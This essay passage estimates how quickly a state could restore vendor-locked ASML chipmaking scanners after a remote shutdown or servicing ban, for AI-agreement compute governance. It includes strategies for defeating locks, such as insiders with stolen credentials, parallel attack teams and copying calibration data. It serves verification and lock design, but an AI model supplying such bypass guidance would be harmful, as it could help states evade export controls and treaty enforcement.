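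A country with many scanners can also use some of them for spare parts. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners in operation, worth more than $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each. ASML does not appear to have confirmed the number. If the estimate is about right, Chinese factories could dismantle 35 scanners to maintain the rest and still have 90 percent of the fleet. The dismantled scanners would supply electronics, sensors and motors, which fail only occasionally, but they would not help for long with parts that wear out at the same rate in every scanner, such as laser components.

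The size of the fleet also makes it easier to work on a lock. China could give ten scanners to its engineers and lose less than 3 percent of its capacity. It could do this with DUV tools before any shutdown, but it has no acknowledged EUV tools to practise on.

### The proposed ban on servicing

In 2024, the American government was already pressing the Netherlands to end servicing in China, according to Fortune. The current proposal is the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). It would order the American government to persuade allies to match its export controls on chipmaking equipment, and would let the government impose those controls on allied companies if the allies refused. Allies would have 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

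The bill would stop ASML from selling immersion scanners to China and could also affect machines that Chinese companies already own. Sjoerdsma (2026), the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on May 12 that ASML might need a licence to maintain such machines for certain customers, and that the American government would reject applications by default. The member who had asked about the bill named SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC as companies it could affect. According to AlgeriaTech, the bill's definition of servicing covers installation, maintenance, remote software updates and technical support, so ASML could not keep helping remotely after its engineers left.

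Accounts of the servicing provisions differ, partly because the House and the Senate have separate texts. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an April 16 revision eased the original servicing restrictions. On June 15, Sjoerdsma told parliament that ASML might still need licences to service machines it had already delivered, and that the final effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions. In late November, @lithos_graphein wrote that the Senate version, which senators had attached to the annual defence bill, would end servicing.

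The Act had not become law by early December 2026. According to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill, in which case Congress could leave it until the following year. Sjoerdsma was to hold talks in Washington on December 9 and 10 to try to block it. If a servicing ban passed, it would provide evidence that is now missing, because analysts could track the output of several hundred scanners after their vendor stopped servicing them. Chinese companies would have little reason to publish the figures, but outsiders could estimate them from the chips on sale.

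### Whether a ban would open the scanners to study

ASML and @lithos_graphein argue that a servicing ban would help China learn to build its own scanners. TrendForce (2024) reported that Fouquet wanted to keep servicing machines in China to retain control of them, so that Chinese companies would not learn to maintain them alone and perhaps leak sensitive information. In October 2026, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

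According to @lithos_graphein, if ASML left, a Chinese toolmaker would be free to service the scanners, take them apart and read the machine data now hidden from the factories. The author expects this toolmaker to be Shanghai Aishengna, a state-backed company. The author considers the data more valuable than the parts, because ASML uses it to refine each new version of its machines and a competitor could do the same. The author thinks China would need such help to be making immersion scanners by 2030, as some estimates predict it will.

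The author doesn't explain in the essay's opening argument why a factory that owns a scanner can't already let Aishengna open it. One likely reason is that a factory caught doing so would risk losing ASML's service and parts, and with them the output of all its scanners. A servicing ban would remove that risk. Remote disablement would remove it even more completely, because dismantling a scanner that has already stopped loses no output. A shutdown meant to delay chip production for a year could therefore help the country become permanently independent of ASML.

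However, the argument has weak points. ASML has presumably protected the hidden data, so a Chinese company would have to bypass that protection before it could learn anything from the data. China could also secretly dismantle one of its 350 scanners without noticeably reducing output, and may already have done so. The people making the argument may have interests of their own. ASML earns money from servicing in China, and outsiders cannot check whether @lithos_graphein works for a company that the ban would hurt.

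The state of China's own programme is also disputed. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) describes Aishengna as a secretive company founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital. It is reportedly coordinating limited production of Chinese immersion scanners. Bits&Chips cites a Korean report that another Chinese toolmaker, SMEE, said it was already mass-producing an immersion scanner that can make ten-nanometre chips, though without specifications. If these reports are accurate, a ban would give China less new knowledge than @lithos_graphein fears, because Chinese engineers already have much of it. They would also be better prepared to repair ASML's machines after a cut-off.

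### What physical access does not provide

Gilli and colleagues are more sceptical about how much a country can learn from having a machine. In their view, an EUV tool in a Chinese laboratory could help engineers understand its components and subsystems and would reveal some of the choices behind its overall design. It could not give them the knowledge needed to make all the parts work together, which ASML built up over decades of trial and error, or ASML's relationships with its suppliers, or the ability to maintain the machine well enough to compete. Such tools have to hold tolerances often smaller than an atom across thousands of interacting processes, so an engineer who copies each part correctly may still build a machine that prints badly.

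An observation by @lithos_graphein supports this. Nikon cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced factories, although @lithos_graphein considers them as good as ASML's. A Chinese copy would presumably have even more trouble replacing ASML's machines.

The two essays disagree less than they seem to. Gilli and colleagues mainly discuss a single smuggled machine or some of its components, whereas @lithos_graphein imagines engineers maintaining 350 working scanners for years. Those engineers would gain experience that a single machine in a laboratory cannot provide. They would be slow at first and make expensive mistakes, but many faults would recur across scanners.

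Restarting a scanner also requires less knowledge than copying one. The country already has the lenses, stages and light source, assembled by experts and in working order. Its operators have run the machine for years and know which settings produce good wafers. They need to understand why ASML's designers chose a particular shape for a mirror only if the mirror has to be replaced. The scepticism of Gilli and colleagues therefore applies less in the first weeks after a bypass and more later, when parts wear out and somebody has to make new ones.

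Former ASML employees could supply some of the missing experience. Gilli and colleagues cite press reports from December 2025 that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine by studying older machines and their components. A prototype is far from a tool that can make chips continuously, but if the reports are right, China has already combined recruited experts with physical access to ASML's technology, and it could use some of the same people to restart a disabled scanner.

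A second claim would matter more if confirmed. In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives that Washington believed an EUV tool could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML denied it, and the American government has published no evidence. On July 10 Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the authorities act on possible breaches of export controls when they have reason to, and that they had none at the time. An EUV tool working in China would almost certainly be running without ASML's engineers or official parts, which would contradict the view that such machines quickly stop without them. Even if China had obtained only an idle machine, its engineers could study the controllers and look for a lock before a vendor used one against them.

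## Estimating how long a state would need

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how long a disabled lithography tool would stay disabled. People who draft AI agreements have thought more about disabling chips than about disabling the machines that make them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found kill switches in four and export controls on chipmaking equipment in two, but their tables list no policy of disabling equipment that a country already has. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes shutting down chip factories, with satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm they are idle.

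An estimate therefore has to come from related evidence. The cases so far give some idea of how long locks last, though mostly against small teams. Designers of locks for AI chips have considered what a government could do to hardware in its possession.

### What a state could do to a chip lock

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers into three tiers. Companies trying to avoid licence fees mostly attack software. Well-funded private groups can also attack the hardware of selected chips. Governments have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its internal signals and edit its circuits. Ansari expects these laboratories to succeed against individual chips, but thinks attacking thousands of them this way would be too expensive even for a government. Ansari therefore recommends that designers make locks that reveal tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections,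 rather than try to make them tamper-proof.

Neither point is very reassuring for lithography tools. Suppose a government has 50 laboratory benches and each lock needs two weeks on a bench. Unlocking 10,000 chips, the smallest number that Petrie (2025) sets out to protect in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would take almost eight years. Unlocking 350 scanners with one protected controller each would take 14 weeks.

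Evidence of tampering also won't deter a country that has openly left the agreement. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) distinguish covert attackers, who fear discovery, from overt ones, who don't. Against overt attackers, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the device before an intruder can extract its keys or bypass its checks.

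Protection of that strength is still largely a research goal. Petrie designed mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend, and treats an open attack by a state as the more "ambitious" case. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the protections in today's AI processors can't be expected to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for chip-monitoring mechanisms that go beyond prototypes and can resist state-level attacks. Scher and colleagues think current technology for remote monitoring probably has flaws that chip owners could exploit. These are opinions about AI chips from experts who all want better protection, which gives them some reason to stress present weaknesses.

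*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for building an AI model into a chip's circuits, estimates that experts would need three to six months and $500,000 to $2 million of equipment to reverse-engineer a 28-nanometre-generation chip. The cost is uncertain because the paper gives a figure of $50,000 elsewhere, which may assume rented equipment. Reading a chip's design is only one step towards defeating a lock. But industrial controllers often use chips of that generation or older, so a protected chip need not delay a well-equipped state for years.

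### The formula

Restoration time for a whole fleet has three terms:

Restoration time = time to a first bypass still needed at the shutdown + recalibration + time to repeat the work across the fleet

The time still needed is the lock lifetime minus the months of useful work engineers have already done, and it can't fall below zero. If a lock takes nine months to bypass and the country has done six months of useful work before the shutdown, three months remain. With the full twelve months of notice in the draft treaty, the country would need no more time after the shutdown.

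Some of this work may have begun for ordinary commercial reasons. ASML is allowed to maintain older DUV scanners in China but not to upgrade them beyond narrow limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*. In December 2024 the US Commerce Department also restricted licences for software that could "jailbreak" DUV tools for finer patterning. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says that Chinese engineers have reportedly kept building their own tools for making seven-nanometre chips on ASML's older equipment. It doesn't mention anyone bypassing a vendor lock, but engineers who adapt a scanner to do more than its maker supports must learn much about its software.

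Engineers can prepare a bypass before the shutdown, but they can't be sure it will work, because the lock is still dormant. If the scanners need permission that expires, the engineers can let it lapse on one machine and practise on that, though ASML might notice. If ASML would instead send a stop command or a disabling update, the engineers may have nothing realistic to practise on until it arrives. A late update could also undo part of their work. But preparation also shortens the other two terms, because a factory can copy its calibration data and train crews in advance.

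### Four kinds of shutdown

The ranges below are judgements about immersion DUV scanners, assuming a government gives the work high priority. Each range has perhaps a two-in-three chance of containing the true figure.

Suppose first that the country has obtained the vendor's credentials in advance, through a bribed employee, a theft or a copied service program. Its engineers would then have the same access to the scanner as ASML's own. The closest precedents are the leaked copies of Deere's dealer program and the Russian importers who obtained working keys under false pretences. The first scanner could print usable wafers after one to six weeks, mostly spent on test prints and adjustment. ASML could prevent this by changing its keys, but it would need to suspect a leak and then reach every scanner before the shutdown.

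A software-only lock doesn't rely on a protected chip. Bypassing such locks took seven and a half weeks on the Polish trains, probably less than a year on the Deere display, and about five months for the median Denuvo game. A scanner has much more software than a train, but a state could assign many more people to the work. It seems reasonable to estimate that the lock would last two to nine months. If the scanner keeps its stored corrections, recalibration might add one or two months, for a total of three to eleven. After a year of preparation, the engineers would mainly have to recalibrate and adapt the bypass to any late changes, which might take one to four months.

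For a lock backed by a hardware root of trust, the best evidence comes from game consoles, whose protection lasted between six months and twelve years. A state laboratory has better equipment than the hobbyists and independent researchers who attack consoles, so six months to three years is a plausible lock lifetime, though a very good design could last longer. Recalibration would add one to three months, for a total of seven to 39 months. A year of useful preparation would reduce that to between one and 27 months. Preparation stays useful longer here than against software, because ASML can't change a chip's built-in code with an update.

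A country that failed to break such a lock could eventually replace the locked scanners with its own. UBS analysts expect Chinese companies to make immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, but don't expect a viable EUV alternative within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. If they are right, a DUV lock would lose most of its effect after about five years even if nobody broke it, while an EUV lock could matter for much longer.

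In the last scenario, the shutdown erases essential data, such as the scanner's stored corrections or part of its control software. Bypassing the check might take two to nine months, as with a software-only lock, but engineers would then have to recalibrate a machine whose errors they no longer knew. The Crimean turbines are a rough guide, since they took about a year to reach a successful test without the manufacturer's help. A scanner has to be far more accurate than a turbine, so recalibration could take six months to two years and the whole restoration eight to 33 months. If the country had a backup that the machine accepts and had also studied the lock for a year, restoration would probably take two to six months.

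| Shutdown | Lock lifetime | Recalibration | First usable wafers, no preparation | First usable wafers, after a year of preparation | Main cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials obtained in advance | 0–2 weeks | 1–4 weeks | Not applicable | 1–6 weeks | Deere's dealer program; Russian false buyers |
| Software-only lock | 2–9 months | 1–2 months | 3–11 months | 1–4 months | Polish trains; Deere display; Denuvo |
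| Hardware root of trust | 6–36 months | 1–3 months | 7–39 months | 1–27 months | Game consoles |
| Essential data erased | 2–9 months | 6–24 months | 8–33 months | 2–6 months, with a backup | Polish trains; Crimean turbines |

The recalibration figures are the least well supported, because none of the cases involved a scanner. A country's first EUV tool would probably take longer in every scenario, since its engineers would have fewer machines to study and a more delicate light source to keep running.

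*AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, offers a standard for judging these figures: an AI pause should keep every country at least two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, mainly to be confident that institutions have one year to react. After a year of preparation, only the hardware root of trust could delay the first scanner that long. However, the essay is about the time to reach dangerous AI, and a country with idle scanners could keep working on AI with the chips it already had.

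### Repeating the work across the fleet

The table ends with one working scanner. If each further scanner takes one crew five working days, and the country has ten crews, the rest follows from simple arithmetic:

350 scanners × 5 working days ÷ 10 crews = 175 working days

That is 35 weeks, or about eight months after the first success. The five days and ten crews are assumptions. The fleet size is @lithos_graphein's estimate. The American Enterprise Institute supports it, describing the fleet as several hundred machines and estimating that China bought close to 90 in 2024 alone. Tom's Hardware mentions only "dozens" of high-end DUV tools, which looks low by comparison unless that count excludes less capable models.

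Crews can also train other crews. If the country starts with ten crews and adds ten more every four weeks, it finishes in about 74 working days, or 15 weeks. Factories can use each scanner as soon as it is repaired. If crews restore scanners at a steady rate, the country loses only half of the fleet's output over the period, so during 175 working days of repairs it loses the equivalent of about four months of full production.

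A state that only wanted AI chips would need far fewer scanners. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies (the separate pieces of silicon that a factory cuts from a wafer), according to the American Enterprise Institute. If each wafer needs 120 exposures and yields 20 good dies, Huawei would need 80,000 wafers and 9.6 million exposures. The institute puts the theoretical maximum for one scanner at 2.4 million exposures a year, so Huawei would need four scanners running at that rate, or 12 running at a third of it. Ten crews could unlock 12 scanners in two weeks. Making ten times as many dies would take 120 scanners, which the same crews could unlock in 12 weeks. The state would also need scanners for memory chips, but it could restore the lines for AI before those for cars and phones. The eight-month figure therefore overstates the delay that matters most to an AI agreement.

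Maintenance and erased data could both slow the work. DUV scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, so the first machines would be due for it before ten crews had reached the last. A fleet of 350 needs about 13 services a week, and without ASML the country would have to take some of the engineers for this from the unlocking crews. Erased data would be a bigger problem. If crews had to measure each scanner's errors from scratch and needed 20 working days per scanner instead of five, ten crews would take 700 working days, or about two years and eight months.

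### What would speed up or slow down the work

A state could afford the bypass. Spread over ten years, the cost of a $25 billion fleet is about $48 million a week, so a government could spend Petrie's $1 billion and recover it by shortening the outage by 21 weeks. It could also have one team attack the software, another attack the protected chip and a third write replacement control software, so that the restoration would take only as long as the fastest approach. But money can't speed up work that has to happen in order. For example, engineers have to print a test wafer and measure it before they know what to adjust next. Legal immunity would help less than money, since it only removes the delays that secrecy and lawsuits cause for private teams.

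A single insider could help more than a thousand new recruits. With working credentials from an employee, a state could get past in days a lock that might otherwise take three years, whatever chip protected it. Former employees without credentials could still explain which of the many controllers contain the lock and which measurements to make first after a restart. Having nobody like this could add months, because few people outside ASML and its largest customers understand a scanner's whole control system, and new engineers would have to learn on machines that the country wants back in production.

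The fewer scanners a country has, the more it will fear damaging one. China would lose less than 1 percent of its fleet if it wrecked three DUV scanners, while a country with five EUV tools would lose a fifth of its EUV capacity if it wrecked one. That country would probably test every step on separate electronics first, which is slower and can miss faults that appear only in the complete machine.

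AI assistance would mostly reduce the time spent reading code. If it halved the lifetime of a software-only lock, the range would fall to between one and four and a half months. It would help less with recalibration, because the stage still has to move, the lens has to warm up, and the tolerances are too tight for much guesswork. As AI improves, recalibration is therefore likely to take up a larger share of the outage.

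ASML has to take almost all its countermeasures before the shutdown. Until then, it can change keys, move functions to its own computers and revise the lock at each service visit. Once the country has disconnected the scanners and sent the engineers home, ASML can no longer repair a flaw in the lock.

### Whether tractors are too simple to be informative

A sceptic could object that a tractor display is no basis for estimating how long a scanner's lock would last. A scanner has far more software, its controllers depend on one another in ways that outsiders don't understand, and a small error makes its output worthless.

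This is a good reason not to use tractors to estimate the recalibration term, and the estimate doesn't. It is a weaker reason not to use them for the lock. A signature check can work the same way on a tractor and on a scanner, and an attacker doesn't need to understand the whole machine to defeat the check. Complexity can even help the attacker. *AI Security Priorities* notes that the most advanced protected computing systems for AI depend on dozens of components, and that a failure in any one of them can expose the model inside. A machine with many controllers from different suppliers gives an attacker similar opportunities.

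Leaving out the tractors and trains would also hardly change the range for a software-only lock. The median for Denuvo games falls in the middle of that range, and Denuvo's developers had years of experience in resisting skilled attackers. The sceptic's point does count against the lower end, because engineers who start with no knowledge of the machine may need more than two months just to find every place where a scanner checks for permission. The objection matters less for a country that has prepared, because its engineers would have had time to learn how the machine works.

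### Whether every lock falls to its owner

People who study hardware security often make the opposite objection, that no lock survives an owner who has the machine and enough time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an interview with a hardware security expert who said that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module, a device built specifically to protect keys, that they had got hold of. The report also describes a graduate student with a laptop who broke a highly certified Intel security component in 2020.

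The same report gives a counterexample. Owners commonly jailbroke iPhones in the early and middle 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. Apple evidently learned to make its locks much stronger, as Microsoft did with the Xbox. However, the iPhone's locks hold partly because Apple keeps releasing updates that fix holes after people find them. A disabled scanner would get no updates, so it would soon be in the same position as the outdated phones.

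The expert is probably right that a determined state would eventually get into almost any scanner, but that doesn't establish how long it would take. A lock doesn't have to last forever to be useful to the other parties to an agreement. Someone with physical access to an Xbox One did break its protection, but only after twelve years. The interview concerns devices whose protection researchers broke, and doesn't cover the hours they spent or the teams that gave up. An owner who gains control of a machine may also find that it no longer has the data it needs to print.

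The objection does justify caution about the upper end of the range for a hardware root of trust. A negotiator who needed a three-year outage could not rely on a protected chip to provide it, because the protection might last only six months and nobody would know beforehand.

### Which design choices matter most

Where the essential data is stored could affect the estimate more than the strength of the lock does. If a scanner needed corrections stored only on ASML's computers, a country could bypass every check and still need months of measurements on each machine. The owner's best defence is to copy the data while the scanner is running. To prevent this, the vendor would have to keep the data encrypted even in use, and the factory would have to accept that it could not recover its own machines after an accident.

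A country can avoid an outage by disconnecting its scanners if the vendor has to send a stop command, but not if the scanners need permission that expires. Petrie chose expiring permission for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hardware that its owner has shielded and taken offline. But if permission lasts only a few days, a failure in the vendor's systems could stop chip factories around the world. Longer permission reduces that risk but gives a departing country more time to produce chips before its scanners stop.

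Spreading the lock through the machine would also make it harder to bypass. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small circuits in each chip, each of which performs an essential function and works only with current permission. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip, whereas one weak point is enough to defeat an ordinary lock. A scanner could similarly have separate checks in the controllers for the stage, the light source and the lens. Petrie suggests mixing several designs so that an attacker can't use one flaw to defeat all the checks.

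Other design choices affect how quickly a first successful bypass spreads to more scanners. If each batch has its own signing key, a stolen key unlocks only that batch. Requiring several parties to approve each use of a key makes it harder for one insider to unlock the scanners. If a bypass had to be repeated from scratch on each scanner and took 20 working days each time, unlocking the fleet would take as long as restoring it after its calibration data had been erased.

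A secure enclosure should be easier to cool in a scanner than around an AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips produce so much heat that a secure enclosure around them is hard to cool without weakening it. A scanner's controllers are a small part of a very large machine, so there should be room for a sealed, well-cooled box. The box would need to destroy its keys when somebody opened it, and the vendor would have to be sure that vibration or a power cut in a working factory could not trigger this.

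Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms for AI chips and another four years to deploy them widely. Scanners stay in use much longer than AI chips, so waiting for new models to replace the old ones would take even longer. ASML could fit new electronics during its regular service visits, but only with the customer's consent or in secret. A government considering leaving an agreement would have good reason to refuse consent and to inspect whatever the engineers installed.
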